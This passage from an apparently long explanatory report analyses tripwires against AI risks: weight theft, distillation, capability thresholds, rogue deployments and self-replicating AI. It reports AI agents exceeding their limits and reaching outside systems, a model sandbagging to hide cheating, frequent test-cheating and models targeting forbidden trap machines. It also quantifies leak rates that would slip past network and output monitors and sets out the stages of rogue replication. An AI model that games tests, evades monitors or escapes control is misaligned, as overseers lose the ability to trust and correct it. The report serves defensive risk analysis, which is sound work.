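| Internal Claude research model | Between April and July: outside connection in the transcript | July: search of old records | The model stops by itself | Detection |
| Claude Mythos 5 and the package registry | Between April and July: outside connection in the transcript | The registry's automatic check, within about an hour | The registry removes the package | Interruption for the first 15 systems; detection at Anthropic |
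| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | June 19: intrusion | By August 12: review of old runs | None reported | Detection |

"Detection" in the last column refers to a milder problem than it did in Schneider's theory. All of these outcomes were detectable, and the companies later found them in their own records, but no alarm was set up to flag them at the time. This is the easiest kind of detection failure to fix, and both companies have since expanded their monitoring.

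The cases are weaker evidence about an AI that is trying to cause a catastrophe. These agents were trying to pass a test or finish a piece of research, and most made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages on a company server and triggered the July 5 alert by using the server so heavily that it broke down. An AI trying to stay hidden would have a reason to avoid both, and it might leave no early signs for people to misread.

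The table also leaves out undetected cases, and Anthropic's two searches can't reliably show how many there are. The first found three incidents, and the second, much broader search found the same three and one more. The formula biologists use to estimate animal populations by catching animals twice would put the total at 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, meaning that the searches missed no cases. But the formula assumes that the searches had independent chances of finding each case, and both used AI to read the company's own transcripts. Neither could find an intrusion that left no trace there.

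For the same reason, the delays in the table are probably too short to be typical. Anthropic's slowest discovery took about seven months. If another intrusion from January is still undiscovered, its delay is already longer than that, but the table can't include it until somebody finds it.

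## Would a tripwire catch the theft of a model's weights?

Whether a tripwire would catch the theft depends on how the thief takes the model. An intruder on a company's servers can copy all the weights at once or send them out a little at a time over months. A competitor can also use distillation, which means collecting the model's answers through its paid service, without breaking in, and training another model to imitate them. A tripwire on outgoing traffic works well against the fast copy. It works against a slow leak only if normal traffic is very steady or strictly limited, and it is almost useless against distillation.

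### Copying everything at once

The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. Anthropic describes its own as "multi-terabyte", which means thousands of gigabytes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, assume that a chatbot's average message takes up 2 kilobytes. At that size, 2,000 gigabytes of weights are as much data as a billion messages. A thief who sent that much out in one afternoon would be noticed, whereas a stolen password is small enough to hide in almost any traffic.

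The large size of a model's weights doesn't help defenders if nobody limits outbound traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another case, the same loosely organized group went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

A limit on outgoing traffic slows the copy down. A link that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second can move 2,000 gigabytes in 27 minutes, but at 50 gigabytes an hour the same copy takes 40 hours. The theft also becomes easier to recognise, because the thief has to use the link at its limit for that whole time. The meter must take readings often enough, though, because a meter that reports once a day could raise a correct alarm after a one-day copy has finished.

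Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls the limits the company introduced in May 2025 "preliminary" and explains that security systems can block the traffic when unusual network use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had taken over much of its other systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before an alarm went off. The work also forced staff to find out which data was leaving and why, and a tripwire depends on that knowledge to distinguish theft from legitimate operation.

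By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Staff had to approve each exception, so a connection to an unfamiliar machine would stand out even if it carried little data. The company had also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights.

The meter has to add up the traffic from all the servers, because a thief could stay under a separate limit on each one. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who controls 10,000 servers needs only a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. With 2,000 gigabytes of weights, that is 0.2 gigabytes per server.

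A thief could bypass the network, for example by stealing a storage device, so companies need other controls too. At Anthropic, employees who need access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Technical controls also keep anyone from saving the weights to cloud storage outside the company's protected area.

Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. They don't cover the most capable state attackers, or employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. According to rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report says that no frontier model developer currently meets the higher standard of covering these groups too. The public version of the report lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't judge how complete the protection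 is.

A bulk copy over a metered link therefore meets all three conditions if the response is automatic or the limit is low enough to give people time to respond. The tripwire won't detect the theft if the thief finds a route without a meter.

### Copying a little every day

A thief can stay below any limit on daily traffic by copying the weights slowly, so the defender needs a running sum such as CUSUM. The alarm comes in time only if the sum reaches the alarm threshold before the thief finishes copying the weights.

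The figures in this calculation are invented for illustration. Suppose the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes, and normal daily traffic varies around its average with a standard deviation of 50 gigabytes. The company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 days. Let W be the size of the weights, L the amount that leaks each day, σ the standard deviation and γ the number of days between false alarms. Then

time to copy = W / L

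time to detect ≈ 2σ² ln(γ) / L²

At 50 gigabytes a day, the leak shifts the traffic by one standard deviation. The thief needs 40 days to copy all the weights, but the alarm goes off after about 18, when the thief has less than half of them. At 10 gigabytes a day, the thief needs 200 days and the alarm takes about 460, so the thief finishes before it goes off.

Copying the weights and detecting the leak take equally long, 87 days, when L is 2σ² ln(γ) / W, or about 23 gigabytes a day. The thief usually finishes before the alarm if the leak is slower than this, and usually after it if the leak is faster.

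For small shifts these detection times are upper estimates, so the table adds the finer approximation used earlier for CUSUM.

| Leak per day | Time to copy everything | Time to detect, simple formula | Time to detect, finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 20 days | 4.6 days | 4.5 days |
| 50 GB | 40 days | 18 days | 15 days |
| 25 GB | 80 days | 74 days | 49 days |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 460 days | 217 days |

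With the finer approximation, the two times are equal at about 12 gigabytes a day instead of 23. The thief still finishes first at 10 gigabytes a day, but only narrowly.

A slower theft is harder to stop, even though it gives the defender more time. Halving the rate of the leak doubles the time available to interrupt it but roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it, at least by the simple formula. Interruption is rarely the problem in a slow leak, because cutting a link takes minutes. The tripwire fails on distinction, because the meter registers every stolen gigabyte but for months the readings look like a slightly busy period.

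A real defender using a moving baseline would miss the slow leak, because the baseline would rise with it. A thief may also need to take much less data than the file on the disk holds. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model's weights about 16-fold with little loss of quality, which weakens the advantage that the weights' size gives the defender.

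Rinberg and colleagues argue that if a thief takes months or years to leak a model's weights, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the leak is complete. This is a good argument about commercial rivals, who want a model as good as the latest ones. It is weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

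### Steadier traffic and hard caps

The defender can improve the odds most by making normal traffic more predictable. The rate below which a thief can expect to finish before the alarm is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation from 50 gigabytes to 10 lowers that rate 25-fold. By the simple formula, the thief would then have to stay below about 0.9 gigabytes a day, and the copy would take about six years. By the finer approximation, the alarm comes first on average however fast or slowly the thief copies.

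Companies can partly control this variation. A server that produces only text has much smaller and steadier traffic than one that also sends images and video. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines and limiting what those machines can send to the ones that assemble the final output. A company could also compare the traffic with the number and length of the answers it has sold, so that it doesn't mistake a busy day for a leak.

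A hard cap on the data leaving a data centre limits theft even if the company can't recognise it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it over the network, whatever method they used. With a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, 2,000 gigabytes of weights would take at least 100 days to steal this way, even if the thief replaced all the legitimate traffic.

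This gives the company at least 100 days to find the intruder in some other way. That is much longer than the 14-day median for Mandiant's cases in 2025, but shorter than the 122-day median for espionage. A cap of about 16 gigabytes a day would give the company 122 days.

A popular service may need to send far more than that. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a company with a 1,000-gigabyte model sends out about 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day. A cap just above normal traffic would guarantee only about one day before a thief could send out the whole model.

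Compressing the answers before they leave allows a lower cap without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that this favours the defender, because text generally compresses better than weights do. The paper also sketches a stricter design, in which a weaker model writes all the text users see and the most capable model only gives very short answers to the weaker model's questions. The link out of the most heavily protected machines then carries very little data, so the cap can be correspondingly low.

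### Checking the answers themselves

A company that only caps outgoing data must count every byte as possibly stolen. It can improve on this if it can show that most of the bytes are genuine model answers, which leaves little room for hidden data.

A language model chooses each token partly at random, using randomness generated from a starting number called the seed. If a trusted machine runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, it should choose the same tokens. An intruder who hides data in the answers has to change some of them, and the trusted machine can detect the differences. Under Schneider's theory, a monitor that sees only one run cannot exactly enforce "no leak". This check partly avoids that limit by producing a second run for comparison.

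The comparison is imperfect because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this left more than one plausible token at about 2% of positions. A thief can hide data in the choice between those tokens, so the check limits how much data leaks but doesn't stop the leak completely.

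For an open model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry stolen data without being flagged. For the example 1,000-gigabyte model, this raises the minimum time to steal a copy from about one day to more than 200 days. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit on what any thief could hide from the check, whatever their method.

The paper is less clear about false alarms. The abstract gives a rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%. Because the check examines every token, 500-token answers would average five false flags each at a rate of 1%, and one false flag per 20 answers at 0.01%. Even the lower rate is far too high for a tripwire that shuts down a service at the first flag.

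*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this problem by combining the evidence from many answers. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each answer being suspicious. If the answers are honest, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler can get rich only by luck.

After each answer, the monitor multiplies its score by

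1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is the highest plausible rate of such mismatches in honest traffic, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before checking the answer.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If one honest answer in ten is suspicious, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Four suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to 915.

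The alarm goes off at 200. In a fair game, the chance of turning one dollar into 200 is at most one in 200, however long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another one in 200 for the chance that they set q too low, which brings the limit on false alarms to 1%. This guarantee is stronger than CUSUM's, because CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. But it holds only while the prompts, the model and the software stay the same as when the company measured q.

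They tested the monitor on four open models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each attack. No honest stream set off an alarm. When the attacker didn't know the seeds, the monitor caught every stream, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A simpler alarm that reacted to the first token classed as dangerous missed this attack and went off in nearly all the honest streams.

The monitor had mixed results against an attacker who knew the seeds. On one model, it caught every stream at a leak of about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On another, it caught none even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's normal answers contained more of the suspicious mismatches. As with network traffic, a thief can take more without being caught when normal operation varies more.

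At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2,000 gigabytes of weights would take almost a year and a half, even if a service sent out a trillion tokens a day and the thief controlled all of them. At the same rate, a typical 256-bit encryption key could leak in fewer than 20 answers of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore don't claim to protect small secrets, and a thief might be able to use a stolen key to get the weights faster.

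The method also relies on safeguards that an intruder would want to attack. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking machine is secure, that nobody can alter the logs, and that the thief can't predict which answers the company will check. They also assume that no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

Anthropic has begun to build such a system. An October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. The company also digitally signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The update doesn't give a limit on how much data could still leak. Anthropic also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years.

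### Imitating the model through its paid service

In distillation, a competitor sends the model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them, without obtaining the weights. The resulting model is usually weaker than a stolen copy, but distillation can transfer valuable abilities. According to Anthropic, the safeguards that limit misuse of the original don't transfer with them.

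Anthropic reports that it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. The table shows the five for which Anthropic gives totals. All the totals are minimums or approximations, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
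| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The figures and the attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. Anthropic says it is highly confident in the attributions but has published only part of the evidence.

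A traffic meter could hardly have detected any of this. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which at 2 kilobytes each adds only about 6 gigabytes to the day's traffic. Long programming tasks would add more, but all of this traffic consists of answers, which the service is meant to send.

Individual exchanges can be just as hard to distinguish from legitimate use. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The requests were genuine customer questions and averaged fewer than six per account per day. SenseTime bought records of conversations from resellers, so some of its training data came from people who were using Claude for their own purposes.

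Anthropic noticed the campaigns by other signs. It looks for irregular account data that points to proxy services, which resell access through many fake accounts. It then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation. It has also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the model's reasoning. In Alibaba's case, a fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. These detection methods are process-based triggers because they respond to who is asking and how. The bad end-state, a rival model with Claude's abilities, exists on machines that Anthropic can't monitor.

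Interrupting an attack is also difficult. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A ban can't recover the answers already collected, and a competitor may not need many. According to rud.is, Anthropic's risk report defines a successful attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in risky abilities such as hacking.

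At Alibaba's peak rate, 10,000 exchanges take about five minutes, and 10,000 transcripts of 50 exchanges each would take about four hours. If the work were split evenly across 5,000 accounts, each account would make 100 exchanges. Any limit low enough to stop this would also stop ordinary customers.

Anthropic therefore also tries to make each answer less useful for training other models. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and a smaller model shortens some of the comments Claude makes between the steps of a task. To test these measures, the company trained other models on the altered transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the gains in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The risk report calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

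Stronger protection for one model can also lead attackers to target another. Zhipu first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When the safeguards made this difficult, its researchers turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Similarly, rud.is reports that Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the easier ways of extracting a model's abilities.

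### After the copy is complete

A stolen copy works without the owner's network, accounts or safeguards. Anthropic warns that thieves could run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, without the company's monitoring. Shutting down the original would not affect the copy. Even if the police seized the thieves' computers, nobody could be sure that there wasn't another copy.

The owner can still try to trace the weights after a theft. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern of tiny changes in the weights that records where and when the owner stored that copy. If the weights turn up later, the pattern shows whose they are and which data centre they came from, so the owner can fix the security flaw and go to court. Adding the mark to a layer took a tenth of a second. The mark survived a short period of further training, but the researchers didn't test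 whether a thief could remove it on purpose. The owner also needs the suspect weights to read the mark, and a thief can prevent this by keeping them private.

A traffic alarm that comes too late to save the weights can still be useful, because the developer can only warn others if it knows about the theft, and early warnings give them more time to protect themselves. If the stolen model is good at hacking, for instance, the developer could use the original to look for the flaws that the thief is likely to exploit, and warn the owners of the affected systems. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a policy proposal, lists the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" separately from any harm that follows.

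The copy also can't do harm until somebody runs it, and running a large model takes expensive hardware. What the thief does with the model may set off other alarms, for example at a bank or a power company. If the model made the copy itself, it would have to find the hardware and money to keep the copy running.

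## Would a tripwire catch slow growth in an AI's capabilities or resources?

Slow growth has no definite end result for a tripwire to detect, unlike a theft of weights, which ends with a finished copy. A model can become slightly more capable with each week of training, or an AI outside its developer's control can gather money, computing power and accounts, without any single step being the harmful one.

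An outcome-based tripwire can't catch growth in an AI's capabilities before the AI does harm, but a capability threshold can if the developer tests often and sets the threshold well below the dangerous level. Growth in an AI's resources is easier to catch inside an AI company than in the wider economy, where the AI looks like an ordinary customer to each bank or cloud provider.

### Telling progress from danger

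Suppose a company trains a model for three months, and the model's score on a programming test rises from 40% to 60%. The company sees the rise and welcomes it, because better programming is what the training was for. If the same training also taught the model to break into well-protected computers, the company couldn't tell from the programming score.

More precise measurement wouldn't solve this problem, because growth in capability is a normal part of AI development, whereas a slow leak of weights is an abnormal event that is hard to distinguish from ordinary network traffic. The second condition therefore fails unless someone decides in advance what level of capability is too high and tests for it directly.

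Karnofsky proposes pairing each such line with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For weapons, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Developers can rely on tests that are easier to run as long as the model fails them, because a model that can't manage one necessary step can't manage the whole task. Once the model passes the easier tests, they can no longer show that it lacks the dangerous capability. If it also passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability, since they have no harder test left.

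### How the threshold worked for Astra

In August 2026 a model went through roughly this sequence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a goal.

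On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence came from a few days of testing. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. The test could therefore not measure any further improvement, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 recently published flaws, and experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

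The phrase "cannot rule out" mattered because OpenAI would have restricted the model up to 25 days later if it had waited for a firm conclusion. Acting on doubt causes more false alarms, but a false alarm of this kind delays some research, which is much less disruptive than the shutdowns of whole services or networks.

Even so, the alarm didn't mark when Astra crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes training experiments on Astra-class models from July 20, and the company had paused some of Astra's training before those began. Astra's training had therefore begun at least 18 days before the alarm. Nobody has published when during training Astra gained the abilities the tests later found.

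The response also had the side effect of shifting computing power to other models. In the week after August 7, the computing power that OpenAI used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. A threshold that applies to one model can stop that model while the laboratory continues at almost the same speed, and another model may reach the threshold next.

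### Where other companies draw the line, and how often they look

OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one has to be. Other companies' definitions are also vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words that can't be measured, such as "severe".

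The scores cover what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. But a vague threshold makes a tripwire hard to enforce, because the people who have to stop a valuable project can always argue that the model hasn't reached it.

Many policies are also vague about timing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve companies addressed how often they would test, and eight set conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early-warning tests "frequently enough" to have notice before a model reached a threshold, but that summary gave no number. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies protections before a model reaches the threshold. In April 2026, the company added a category called "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes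 this as an improvement but criticises the policy for still depending on the company's judgement.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The reports cover all its public models, but they cover internal models only when the company decides that those models add significant risk. To make that decision well, Anthropic must already have tested the internal model. It also assesses each model at release, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Both the reporting schedule and the release date have little to do with when a model in training becomes dangerous.

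### How far a model can get between two tests

Recent progress gives some idea of how much an AI's capabilities can change between tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete, without help, the research tasks its staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the change may come from staff choosing different tasks to hand over.

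Other measures have moved much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, leading models scored under 1% in March and at least 70% in November.

Neither number measures danger, but they can serve as examples of speed. If a score grows steadily, the developer needs a safety margin of

margin = growth per month × (months between tests + months to evaluate and respond)

Scores on the research tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 8.8. In the table, evaluating a result and acting on it is assumed to take half a month.

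| Time between tests | Margin at the research-task rate | Margin at the ARC-AGI-3 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21 points | 57 points |
| 3 months | 12 points | 31 points |
| 1 month | 5 points | 13 points |
| 1 week | 2 points | 7 points |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50%. At the slower rate, a developer who tests every six months would have to set the alarm at 29%. At the faster rate, no setting would work with six-monthly tests, because the alarm would have to go off at a score below zero, but monthly tests would allow an alarm at 37%.

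Real progress is less steady than this. A new training method can produce several months' worth of gains at once, so tests tied to training, such as one after every fixed amount of computing, would track the risk better than tests tied to the calendar. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves in this direction. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

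A threshold on the average success rate could also miss a sharp rise in a single dangerous skill. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights the same contrast.

### When a model does worse than it could

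Frequent tests don't help if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging among the reasons why AI needs stricter safeguards than older industries. A model that passes a test without cheating has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too. Testers can't tell the difference when a model that is holding back gives the same wrong answer as one that can't solve the problem.

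At least one model has deliberately lowered its own result. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a model that got hold of the answer key to its task, then made its answer worse because a perfect score might have shown that it had cheated. The model was hiding cheating rather than a dangerous ability, but sandbagging would require the same behaviour.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates a model's score. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. So a developer can't correct for dishonest results by assuming that the true ability is always somewhat higher than the score.

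The best current way to notice such behaviour is to read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the most advanced models of early 2026 needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. This is good evidence about hard tasks but weaker evidence about sandbagging, because deciding to get a question wrong takes much less thought than solving it, and a model might do so without writing anything revealing. The probes in *Telling FIBS* don't have this weakness, but their success on a known set of test cases doesn't guarantee that they would work on a new model.

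A company can also compare a model's test results with its ordinary work. OpenAI's staff give their agents real research tasks, and the company measures the results. A model that deliberately did badly on tests of research ability would have to do badly at work too, or the difference would reveal this. That would be difficult, since training rewards the model for finishing such tasks. This check works for programming, AI research and some kinds of hacking, which companies use models for every day. It doesn't work for biological weapons, because nobody at the company is asking the model to make them.

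An outcome-based tripwire for growth in capability fails on distinction, and better sensors can't fix that. A capability threshold can replace it, as it did for Astra, but only if tests reveal the model's ability and that ability doesn't grow by more than the margin between consecutive tests. The third condition is easier to meet. As long as the model is still on the developer's own machines, the developer can stop training it within hours, and crossing the threshold hasn't yet hurt anyone.

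### A small deployment inside an AI company

An AI trying to gain resources can find them most easily at the company that made it, which already has the hardware, the weights and the user accounts. METR studied this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

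METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

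Agents overstepped their limits to finish difficult tasks, or to appear to have finished them, and extra computing power helps with that. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. According to 80,000 Hours, the opening he found was enough to run about one copy of a leading model unobserved. He didn't think Anthropic's monitoring would reliably catch any particular rogue action. But a model needs many actions to achieve anything, and he estimated the company would catch it within a few days, or at most a few weeks. Anthropic could then find and reverse most of what it had done.

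His reasoning depends on how small chances add up. If each action has a chance q of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that somebody notices at least one of n actions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that any one action is discovered, is 1%, a single action almost always goes unnoticed, but the chance of discovery after 300 actions is 95%. A company also keeps several kinds of record that have to agree, including cloud logs, bills and network traffic. To stay hidden, agents would have had to keep all of these consistent, and METR found them poor at this sort of planning. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling good strategies for getting past Anthropic's monitoring from bad ones.

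The events of July partly tested this estimate. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before the company's own alarm went off, which fits "a few days, or at most a few weeks". They also failed to hide from the staff who investigated the two earlier alerts, as METR's conclusion suggested. METR's assumption that the company would then prioritize the shutdown held up less well, since OpenAI continued testing after both alerts.

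Anthropic's January intrusion took about seven months to find, far longer than Rein's estimate. But that run ended on its own within a day or two. A deployment that keeps running adds to the logs and the bills every day, so its owner keeps getting new chances to notice it.

These findings are from the spring, and METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Legitimate use has also grown. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for each workday of human labour. The value of the median researcher's daily agent use then rose by 62% between September and October, to $2,400, and for the heaviest tenth of users it was at least $23,000. The usage of one unauthorised copy would go unnoticed in a total this large and growing this fast.

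A tripwire on total spending would therefore be nearly useless. A company can do better by matching every running job to a person who authorised it and stopping any job without one. This replaces a question about amounts with a yes-or-no question, as Anthropic did when it cut off internet access by default in hacking tests. The rule still misses an agent that hides extra work inside an authorised job.

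OpenAI has also added a process-based check. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that examine the internal activity, reasoning and actions of the company's most capable models for signs such as unauthorised access. Although the monitors need about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor, OpenAI considers them necessary and has required them since August 7 whenever Astra uses tools.

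### What an AI on the loose would have to do

Researchers call it rogue replication when an AI runs beyond its developer's control, pays for its own hardware and makes more copies of itself. Outside the company, no single party holds all the records of this activity. The table divides the scenario into stages and lists who might notice each one.

| Stage | Who could notice | What the observer would see |
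|---|---|---|
| Get the weights out | The developer | A very large transfer of data |
| Open accounts | Online platforms, banks | One more new customer |
| Rent hardware | A cloud provider | A customer with a steady, heavy workload |
| Earn money honestly | Clients, payment companies | A freelancer or a small online business |
| Steal money | Victims, banks | A fraud |
| Start more copies | Several cloud providers | More customers of the same kind |
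| Survive a shutdown | Investigators | Similar accounts opening elsewhere |

A traffic alarm can catch the first stage, the theft of weights, if the weights are copied over a connection it monitors. An AI can skip this stage if its developer has published the weights, or if a thief is already running a copy. After this stage, fraud is the only activity that looks clearly different from legitimate business.

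The models of spring 2026 were weakest at making money. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to earn as much as possible, according to 80,000 Hours. It earned nothing in four attempts. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a San Francisco shop. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

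Both results are from models that newer ones have overtaken, and four days is a short time to start a business. The exact level matters so much because a copy must earn more than it costs to run before it can fund more copies. In an example with invented figures, running one copy costs $1,200 a day. If a copy earns nothing, $5,000 lasts about four days. If it earns 90% of its costs, the money lasts longer but still runs out. If it earns 110% and spends the surplus on more copies, the number of copies grows by 10% in each period.

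With a period of one week, one copy becomes two after about seven weeks and 1,000 after about 17 months. Those 1,000 copies would cost $1.2 million a day. If copies went from earning slightly less than they cost to earning slightly more, the problem would grow without limit instead of dying out. But for more than a year it would grow slowly enough for people to respond, if anyone recognised the problem.

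### Many observers, each with one customer

People disagree about whether anyone would recognise slow growth. The optimistic argument applies Rein's reasoning to the whole economy. To run 1,000 copies of itself, an AI has to deal with many banks, cloud providers, clients and platforms. If 50 companies each have an independent 2% chance of noticing something wrong, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

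These companies' chances of catching an AI are not independent, because most of them ask similar questions, such as whether the customer's papers are in order and whether the bill is paid. An AI that satisfies one company will probably satisfy the others.

A small case reported by 80,000 Hours shows how an AI can look like an ordinary customer. METR instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to use a particular account to reach an older AI model. The account had run out of credit, so Claude searched the internet, found someone offering a free model, and used that instead. For whoever ran the free service, Claude was one more visitor using it as intended.

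The distillation campaigns against Claude are evidence both that a tripwire could catch slow growth and that it could miss it. Each account revealed little on its own, but Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts, which it could do because they all belonged to its own customers. A bank in one country and a cloud provider in another have no routine way to combine their records, and privacy law may forbid it.

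Traps can get around this problem. A trap is a machine or file that looks valuable but that no legitimate user has any reason to touch, so any contact with it is a sign of trouble. OpenAI used traps in a simulated version of ExploitGym and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests. Astra never went for them. Traps would be useful against an AI that breaks into computers for their resources, but they would not detect an AI that rents servers, because it has no reason to go near a trap.

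### Stopping the growth without finding every copy

The third condition is hard to meet once the copies have spread. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, but that stops only the copies running on that account, and the rest can keep earning money. Finding them all may be impossible if some run on personal computers.

However, defenders don't need to find every copy to stop the growth. In the example, where the number of copies rises by 10% a week, shutting down one in ten each week would be enough, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. Outcome-based tripwires work best in cases like this, because the companies wouldn't have to know that they were dealing with an AI. A bank that freezes an account after a fraud cuts off the income whether the fraudster is a person or a program.

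The method contains the problem without removing it. If the number of copies fell by 1% a week, it would take more than a year to halve. The method also becomes much harder to carry out if the AI is good at business. If the number of copies would otherwise double every week, the companies would have to shut down more than half of them each week to make the number fall.

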